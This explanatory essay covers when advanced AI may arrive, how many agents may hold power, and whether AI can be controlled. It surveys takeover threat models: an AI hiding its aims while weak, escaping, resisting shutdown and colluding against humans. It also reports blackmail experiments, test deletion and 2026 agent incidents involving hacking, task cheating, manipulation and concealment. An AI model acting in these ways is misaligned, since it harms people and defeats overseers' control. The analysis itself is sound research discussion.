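# When advanced AI arrives, how many powerful agents it yields and whether it can be controlled: scenario analysis of the three questions

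## Three questions about advanced AI, and how a scenario differs from a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made AGI part of its mission, and governments as well as companies are now concerned about AGI's timing. Forecasters, officials and safety researchers disagree on when such AI will arrive, whether one agent or many will then hold power, and whether people can keep control of the AI.

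Each of these questions can mean several things. The answers depend on which milestone counts as the arrival of advanced AI, how agents are counted, and who would control the AI. People who don't specify these often argue about different questions.

### When: the choice of milestone

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved his median date for this milestone (the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of reaching it) from late 2029 to mid-2028.

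An Automated Coder is not yet AGI, and AGI has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and related terms. (Language models drafted most of the paper's text, and the researchers checked it.) The paper's own working definition is the economic one given above. Another compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory; GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. A definition based on autonomy requires a system to form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its capabilities.

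A system could do most paid work without having goals beyond its current task. Even a system that meets none of the eight definitions could help somebody build a biological weapon. Forecast dates also depend on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Even with the definition fixed, "arrival" is ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect jobs, productivity or the balance of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

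Diffusion is the spread of a capability from laboratories into ordinary economic and social use. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first used electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot requires much less change than reorganising a factory around one.

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from about human level to far beyond it. For example, a laboratory would have seen a takeoff if its AI matched its researchers in January and far surpassed them by June. Writers measure the speed of takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and reserved "fast" for minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before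 it first doubles over one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would be extremely rapid by historical standards. If the gains come inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the systems, a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure could be over while economic growth still looks ordinary.

### How many: one agent, several, or a million copies

In a unipolar outcome, one agent, human or AI, holds decisive power. An example is a state with AI-run forces that no rival can resist. In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold power and none can dominate the rest, as with today's great powers.

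A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI that could disable every rival's weapons before anyone fired them would have one. The term is Bostrom's, and Takahashi (2023) defines it more strictly in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. The first state to build AGI might not meet that requirement. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats AGI as something a state must still convert into wealth, power and influence, which it may fail to do.

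Bostrom also named the end state a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a tyranny, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if its followers gave one another preferential treatment, so that people had an incentive to join, and could monitor and enforce compliance well enough. A singleton can therefore form by agreement, without anybody first gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

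A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise stay out of sight. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The drawback, in Bostrom's account, is that everything depends on the one singleton. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. That view concerns the very long run, gives no date, and leaves open whether people or machines would be in charge.

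AI agents are harder to count than states because software can be copied. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. The original and its copies might count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify persistent units with stable, coherent goals, arguing that a penalty deters nobody if it falls on the wrong unit.

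*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) uses a small simulation to isolate the role of the counting rule. Sixteen planning programs and sixteen exact copies handled sixty-four route-planning tasks for customers under three sets of institutional rules. One set treated a copy as a new supplier with its own duties and pay. Another gave a program and its copies a single shared duty. The routes, checks and completion times were identical in all three runs, so the programs' behaviour could not show how many suppliers there were.

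Other researchers use different measures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring the computation performed, which avoids having to decide what counts as an individual. CNAS counts states, distinguishing cases where neither, one or both of the United States and China have AGI. CFG, a Brussels think tank, classifies its scenarios partly by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. For a question about power, the agents' goals matter more than any of these measures. If one company's model runs as a million copies, it is one agent by lineage and a million by instance. Whether the copies amount to one holder of power depends on whether they would act together in a conflict.

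### Control: by which people

Control is people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems. An engineer who can halt a model halfway through a task, and keep it halted, controls that model. The engineer's employer may also control it, while customers and the public may have no control.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a widely used definition of the opposite case, loss of control. As quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. An AI that obeyed a dozen people and ignored everybody else would not meet this definition, because those dozen people would still control it. One of the four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is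 a US national project that leads to American global dominance. If the project succeeded on its own terms, the AI would be under human control, but people in countries such as Nigeria or China would have no share in that control.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is misaligned in this sense. A system can be aligned or controllable without being both. It might do exactly what its makers want even though nobody could stop it if it did otherwise, or it might be badly misaligned but have a working off-switch. Sometimes a failure of one threatens the other. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.

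### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives a probability for a dated, checkable event. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. People use it to test plans, even if they don't think it likely. A plan sets out what to do, and under what conditions. A town on a river may have a forecast that gives a 5% chance of a serious flood next year, a flood scenario that the fire brigade uses for rehearsals, and an evacuation plan.

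Only the forecast can be scored when its date arrives. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, cites an argument that a scenario has no meaningful probability except relative to other scenarios, because any exact future is one among infinitely many. If a scenario stands for a cluster of similar futures, people can still judge it more or less likely than another. Showing that a scenario's exact events are improbable is therefore weak criticism, though it is also a mistake to call the scenario a prediction.

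Much of what looks like prediction about AI is scenario analysis. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues say progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, but they assign no probabilities to these outcomes. CNAS starts from the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists and works out the choices Washington and Beijing would face. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that place participants in an AI crisis, with a simulated National Security Advisor leading the discussion. According to Sarma and colleagues, the participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

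A plan then needs triggers, and Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require planners to revisit any part of the plan that assumed advanced AI would arrive late.

A car insurer can optimise for the best available forecast of accident rates, but deep uncertainty makes it hard for planners to do the same for advanced AI. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the driving forces fit together, how probable different values of the key variables are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. All three apply to AI. Researchers dispute whether AI that does AI research would set off a runaway loop or run into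 bottlenecks, and their dates for AGI are decades apart. American and Chinese officials are unlikely to put the same value on American dominance.

More data may not help much, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same evidence often reach very different conclusions. Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy tuned to one best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. Planners therefore work with sets of scenarios, usually built around the factors that matter most and are least certain.

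### Eight futures from three answers

With each question cut down to a yes or a no, there are already 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures.

| AGI by the end of 2030? | One agent holds decisive power? | Some people control the strongest AI? | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A national project wins the race, and its officials can still switch the system off |
| Yes | Yes | No | One AI system takes over |
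| Yes | No | Yes | Several states and companies each direct their own AGI |
| Yes | No | No | Competing AI systems run the economy, and nobody can stop them |
| No | Yes | Yes | A world republic forms, and it governs AI |
| No | Yes | No | AGI comes late, but one system then races ahead of everybody |
| No | No | Yes | AI spreads over decades, under ordinary law |
| No | No | No | People come to depend on many AI systems that they can no longer shut down |

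A "no" in the first column covers both late arrival and no arrival. Takahashi includes an "upper-bound" scenario in which engineered AI never learns to operate without human instructions. The rows are not equally likely, and the answer to one question may change how likely the answers to the others are. More detailed answers produce more futures. If the options for control are "nobody", "a few people" and "many people", there are twelve futures instead of eight.

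Four positions account for most of the debate. Some researchers expect a single AI system to improve so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage and escapes everyone's control. Others expect rivals to keep pace with one another, so that many AI systems, and the people or firms behind them, share power. Those who compare AI with electricity expect it to spread slowly enough for existing institutions to manage. Scenario planners look for policies that would work in several of these futures, without predicting which one will happen.

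## The case that one system pulls ahead and escapes control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that a superintelligent AI would escape control and take over. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. The view goes back to the 1960s, and Bostrom worked it out at length in *Superintelligence*. The version in which a single system wins rests on six premises. One is purely philosophical, and the other five depend at least partly on facts about AI, so evidence could support or undermine them.

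| Premise | Type of claim |
|---|---|
| AI that can do AI research will quickly improve far beyond human level | Empirical |
| One system will get so far ahead that its rivals can't stop it | Empirical |
| A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal | Philosophical |
| Today's training methods won't reliably give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend | Empirical |
| Almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and stop rivals | Partly logical, but whether real systems act on those reasons is empirical |
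| A superintelligence could defeat humanity | Empirical |

### From self-improvement to a runaway lead

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

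Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Jeff Kaufman (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes this to mean that Good feared people would otherwise destroy themselves. Later writers have worried more about Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

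Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, identifies the missing assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows without limit. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Only evidence about AI research can show which pattern is closer to the truth.

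MIRI expects the gains to continue well past human level. *The Problem* (2025), which sets out its current case, points to the game of Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution couldn't easily enlarge the human brain, because a bigger head needs a wider birth canal, which makes it harder to walk upright, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. These facts are good evidence against a natural ceiling at human level, but weaker evidence about how fast the gains will come. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately, while much scientific research offers no such quick feedback.

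An intelligence explosion could in principle speed up every laboratory together, but Yudkowsky argued that it would happen in one place. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he contrasted AI with earlier sources of progress. Natural selection produced human brains, but the brains didn't speed up natural selection. Human researchers improve their tools but can't redesign their own brains. An AI that rewrote its own design would use each improvement to find the next one, and could get far ahead of the rest of the world before anybody copied it. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it planned to outgrow its competitors and take over much of the economy. He doubted that investors should believe such a company, because innovators usually gain more by trading improvements than by keeping them all to themselves.

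Much therefore depends on what a leading project shares. The essay *Paths to singleton* gives several reasons why rivals might keep up. The leader might sell its advances or rent out its AI, its secrets might leak, and rivals can copy a proven method faster than the leader can find a new one. But if most progress stays inside the project, the leader could stop serving customers and put all its AI to work on improving itself. If its AI then made a year's worth of ordinary progress every week, a three-month lead would equal about thirteen years of progress at the old pace.

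### From a lead to dominance

Bostrom argued that the number of winners depends on the speed of takeoff. The gap between the first and second country to develop a strategic technology has usually been a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

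A large lead doesn't have to end in conquest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders dislike gambling with what they already have and need subordinates who will carry out their orders, while an AI with open-ended goals and obedient copies might have neither restraint. In his takeover scenario, the system first becomes good at AI research and uses that to acquire other skills, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. It hides its aims while it is weak and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

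*Paths to singleton* discusses why strong agents today don't take everything from weaker ones. Conquest takes a lot of resources, and it destroys much of what the conqueror wanted, since a person's skills are often worth more than their land. These reasons may not apply to AI. A much stronger system could win with few resources, and could run copies of itself on the computers it seized, using them as well as their previous owner did.

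A power-seeking system also has a reason to act early. Any rival that it leaves alone may get in its way, or may overtake it and attack first. Whether it can stop the rival depends on three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. A rival 60 days behind will be ready on day 80, far too late, while one five days behind will be ready on day 25, five days before the attack is ready. If takeoff takes equally long for both systems, its length doesn't affect the outcome, so a long takeoff doesn't protect a rival whose lag is longer than the time an attack takes.

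The leader must also think an attack is worth the risk. Say it values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 40 and a failed attack at 20. Attacking then has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above 25%. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth −200, the chance of success must be above 80%. A system that isn't sure it is ahead has another reason to defend itself instead of attacking. The two might also make a deal. *Paths to singleton* describes one that would leave a single agent in charge without a war. A weaker AI with 30% of the pair's combined resources surrenders, and the stronger one rewrites its own goals to spend up to 30% of those resources on what the weaker one wanted.

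### Why capability does not bring good goals

All of this assumes that the leading system wants power. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily be wise or kind. Stockfish, the leading chess program, plays far better than any person, and a faster computer makes it better at winning without giving it any interest in fairness or mercy. An AI could likewise know what people value well enough to pass an ethics exam without caring about those things itself. Some philosophers would reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully understood morality would feel moved to act on it. Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that a brilliant system *could* have terrible goals.

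MIRI makes the stronger, empirical claim that a superintelligence built with current methods very probably *would* have goals its developers didn't intend. Developers write a learning algorithm, which produces a network whose workings they mostly can't read. They need to choose a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it (outer alignment), and they need a way to get any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment). MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

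Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but that didn't become their goal. They developed, among many other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. In the same way, training might give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only as long as the AI has few options. The analogy is imperfect, since developers choose the training data and can correct mistakes during training. MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but thinks both produce the simplest solution that works well enough.

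MIRI also argues that most possible goals would be bad for people, so not knowing what an AI will want shouldn't reassure us. But developers don't pick goals at random, and the proportion of bad ones matters only to the extent that training fails to produce the goals they intend.

Testing may not reveal that a system has the wrong goals. A system that can't yet take over has reason to behave well whether it is trustworthy or waiting for its chance. The first real test would come when it was already strong enough to take over, and MIRI thinks developers would have to get many things right on that first try. Critics reply that this argument depends on an abrupt jump, and that if capabilities grow gradually, developers can learn from failures in systems slightly weaker than the dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a jump in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,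 in which a fictional AI gains both the ability and the desire to escape almost overnight. Clara Collier complains in her review, *More Was Possible*, that they don't fully explain their premises.

### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better if they had more money and computers and nobody switched them off. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals give a system reasons to seek the same intermediate ones. A system also has a reason to protect its goals from change, because if its developers retrain the theorem prover to sell shoes, it will prove fewer theorems.

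Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that machines will want to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 *Scientific American* article that people have a drive to survive because they evolved, and that AI, which didn't evolve, has no such drive unless somebody builds it in. MIRI replies that a system has a reason to keep itself running if that makes it more likely to achieve its goal, even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that has to stay on to fetch coffee.

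The reply does show that a system could resist shutdown without any inborn fear of death. How strong a reason it has to resist depends on its goal. A program that has ten seconds to summarise a letter gains nothing from existing next week, and a system whose main goal is to obey its operators has a reason to let them switch it off. So the argument applies mainly to systems that pursue long-term goals and give too little weight to human instructions.

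MIRI expects developers to build systems of the first kind because they are useful. An AI can finish a long project only if it notices obstacles and keeps working around them. MIRI regards this persistence as nearly the same as having a goal, and says that early ChatGPT's seeming lack of goals and its poor performance on long tasks are connected. If that is right, companies that want AI to manage month-long projects will also get systems with more reason to treat human interference as an obstacle. But a persistent system might still count its operators' permission as part of the task, and whether training can make it do so reliably is an empirical question.

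### Whether intelligence is enough to win

Intelligence by itself doesn't move matter or command armies. Maciej Cegłowski made this objection in the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), with the example that Stephen Hawking's brilliance as a physicist wouldn't have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier.

MIRI argues that people build AI to affect the world and therefore give it access to the world. Software can act through the machines it controls and the people it persuades. MIRI asks readers to picture advanced AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI thinks such a nation would win a conflict because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

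Faster thinking, however, speeds up only part of invention. If physical experiments take up a tenth of a research project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. MIRI accepts that such bottlenecks exist, comparing them to the traffic that keeps a faster car from making a shopping trip much shorter. But it expects a superintelligence to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because every real test is slow and expensive. A superintelligence might also work with microorganisms or tiny machines, which would let it run experiments much faster. Nobody knows how far simulation could replace experiments in, say, weapons design. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

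MIRI argues that a superintelligence would have reason to trade with humanity only while it gained more from trade than from taking people's resources. This is a reply to the hope that it would prefer to trade because, according to the economic principle of comparative advantage, even somebody who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. When cars replaced horses, people sent many of the horses to be made into glue instead of finding new ways to trade with them. Similarly, a superintelligence might achieve more of its goals by running copies of itself on the land and energy that people need to stay alive.

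### MIRI's position and the year since the book

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Its research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI wants a worldwide halt. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut the work down. MIRI thinks solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. It worked on the problem for many years and now says on its website that these efforts failed to prevent the current emergency.

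This forecast could come true without one AI system pulling ahead of the others, because MIRI argues only that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans. Two evenly matched systems that were both indifferent to people could be as deadly as one. MIRI could therefore be right about extinction even if Yudkowsky is wrong about one project getting far ahead of the rest of the world. The forecast still depends on four premises that are at least partly empirical. For there to be a 90% chance that all four are true, each would need a probability of about 97%, assuming each is equally likely given the ones before it. Others who take the danger seriously are less certain. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, has suggested telling governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, though in April 2024 Hinton also put the risk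 at more than 50%.

Events in 2026 tested parts of the argument. On 16 September, a year after the book came out, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described how AI agents had started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. It reported that groups of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and that agents had manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic. The day before, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) had urged people to act on the warning signs immediately.

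In the book, the fictional AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. According to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), Soares now thinks a real escape would probably go faster. When he was asked in an October 2026 podcast whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he said it looked that way. Yet he found some hope in the July attack, in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had demonstrated part of the argument to the public and, as far as anyone knows, had done no lasting harm.

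The attack is evidence for the premises about goals and instrumental reasons, because many of the agents tried to hide what they had done even though nobody had given them a survival instinct. It is much weaker evidence that one system could get ahead of every rival or defeat humanity, since people found out about the agents within weeks and none of them came close to decisive power.

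## The case that many AI systems will share power

An AI system would have to improve much faster than all its rivals to beat them. Robin Hanson doubts that any system could, because he expects projects to learn from one another. The engineer Eric Drexler expects companies to build many limited systems instead of one general agent. Paul Christiano expects slightly weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest one arrives. All three still expect major changes. As early as 2008, Hanson thought the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster within a century.

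People who expect several AI systems to share power disagree about whether that would be good. Some hope that rival systems will keep one another in check, while others fear that competition will push people aside without any AI seizing power.

### How far improvements spread

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson guessed that one AI would have to double its capability sixty times, or roughly once every three hours, to go from unimportant to unstoppable in about a week.

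Hanson then asked whether such growth could come from an AI system's architecture, which is its overall design, or from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill inside it. If growth came mainly from a few insights about architecture, one team could get far ahead. But twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by only about a million, and Hanson thought a takeover would need far more than that. If content matters more, developers gain by adopting common standards and building on one another's work, so the whole industry might grow very fast with no project far in front.

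Yudkowsky argued that AI systems can't easily trade what they have learned. Two systems that each learn what an apple is will store the concept in different forms, so a third system will usually find it easier to learn the concept from scratch than to import it. Hanson answered that academics neglect compatibility because they care more about publishing papers than building real systems, whereas companies try much harder to match standards. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that anyone could create human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

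That last remark now looks wrong, since modern language models get most of their abilities from training a fairly simple architecture on enormous amounts of text. But Hanson also said that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, and the text supplies a large part of that knowledge. Most laboratories can get much the same text, so it is unlikely to give any one of them a lasting lead.

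A lead also lasts less time when AI speeds up the research that all projects share. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) describes a leading project that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. If the leader is 30 ideas ahead and public research yields ten ideas a year, a rival that relies on public research needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If AI speeds up public research tenfold, the rival needs less than four months. However, four months may be enough for a leader that can prepare an attack in one month, and the effect disappears if laboratories stop publishing.

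### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which each service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or planning a route. Developing new services is also a set of tasks, so other services can do it. One interprets what a customer wants, another suggests designs, and others build, test and monitor the result. Together the services could do everything a general agent could, including AI research, but none would need to pursue a long-term goal or rewrite itself. The world would already have superintelligent abilities by the time somebody could build a powerful self-improving agent.

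*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) collects the main objections. Peter McCluskey suggested that people using such services to cure cancer would divide the work into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. They would be tempted to use a single agent instead, because it could skip the checks and might finish hours or months sooner. Rohin Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems that learn a whole task from start to finish had overtaken systems with a more structured design. He expected services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

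Hanson replied by pointing to the economics of firms. A company tends to do a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its core business or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise does better to buy from a supplier. This is one reason most scholars no longer expect, as Marx did, that unregulated firms would merge into a few giants. Hanson expects large AI systems to need internal divisions too, and thinks the critics are too quick to assume that AI will break with the whole history of software and business.

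Since 2019 developers have mostly trained one large model on general data and then adapted it to many uses, so the same model can translate, write code and describe pictures. That counts against Drexler's picture of a separate system for each task. But a company can still give copies of a general model short, bounded jobs, so the trend doesn't show that a unified agent must take over. Drexler's model also doesn't specify who owns the services. If one company owned most of them, it could hold decisive power even though none of its AI systems did.

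### Weaker systems come first

Christiano's February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that the strongest AI will arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already transformed. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. And an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would affect the economy and military power almost as much. A system that could have overpowered everyone in 2018 might therefore have no great advantage over rivals whose own systems were nearly as good.

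Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is based on economic growth. It requires a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. As quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the test also has a version for longer periods, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The slower doubling has to end before the faster one begins because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles, provided output doesn't fall in the other three years.

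| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 100 | 119 | 141 | 168 | 200 | 400 | Slow |
| World B | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 226 | Fast |

In World A, governments and companies have four years of extraordinary growth in which to notice what is happening and build up their own AI, while in World B they get almost no warning from the economy.

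When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the essay together, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions usually come first but denied that they have nearly the same effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it wasn't yet useful. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane weren't working aeroplanes that were just 80% slower. A small gain in ability can also change what a system has reason to do. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

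They also disagreed about chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge jump in general ability. Christiano had already argued in his essay that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI useful and will therefore find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky objected that this only explains why AI might develop differently and doesn't show that the intermediate steps exist.

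One weakness of the test is that it measures economic output rather than progress in AI. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence kills everyone, partly because regulation keeps weaker systems from changing much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a milder case, in which AI improves steadily but drives so little of the economy at first that its effect on output comes late and suddenly. The test could therefore indicate a fast takeoff after years of gradual technical progress. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

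### The hope that rivals will check one another

Many people who worry about a single winner would prefer several, even if they thought one more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised technology, sets out the case for having several. A sole authority could fix its values for ever. If one power had done that for the whole world in 1700, slavery might still be legal. The top position in a sole authority would attract ruthless people, and nobody outside could remove them. A single flaw or successful attack could bring down the whole system. Deceptive AI would be more likely to go unnoticed, because one organisation would test its systems less thoroughly than many competing groups.

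The essay concedes that having several powers would also be dangerous. More people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons, and each power would have to worry that another might attempt a takeover. Some of the remedies it proposes are technical. For example, if AI negotiators could read each other's code, each could check in advance whether the other would keep a bargain.

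Rivals might still fight. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which intelligence officers tell a nuclear power's leaders that within three months a rival will have a superintelligence and be able to disable their weapons. The leaders might strike while they still can. Supporters of a multipolar world reply that a bid for sole power provokes this attack, and that inspections and treaties could reassure everyone that nobody is making such a bid.

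The essay's author puts rough numbers on the choice:

| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole power | 2/3 | 1/4 | about 17% |
| Shared power | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58% is the chance that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses power. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can think a bid for sole power is more likely and still think shared power is the more likely good outcome. Much also depends on definitions. In one of the essay's multipolar stories, which Bostrom would probably call a singleton, the nuclear powers together build a single superintelligence in one inspected data centre to serve all their governments.

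Rival AI systems might also collude against people. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't leave one another behind than that they won't collectively leave humans behind. If they didn't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves. A group that took everything from people would weaken those institutions, and each member might wonder whether it was next. He thought people who owned assets such as land could live well on a tiny fraction of a vast income.

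Yudkowsky replied that AI systems could inspect one another's source code and watch all their investments at once, so they wouldn't need the institutions that humans use. If he is right, the code-reading negotiators that would help rivals make peace would also help them collude. Hanson's protection works best if AI systems can't easily tell humans apart from the next potential victim, but humans are easy to tell apart from machines.

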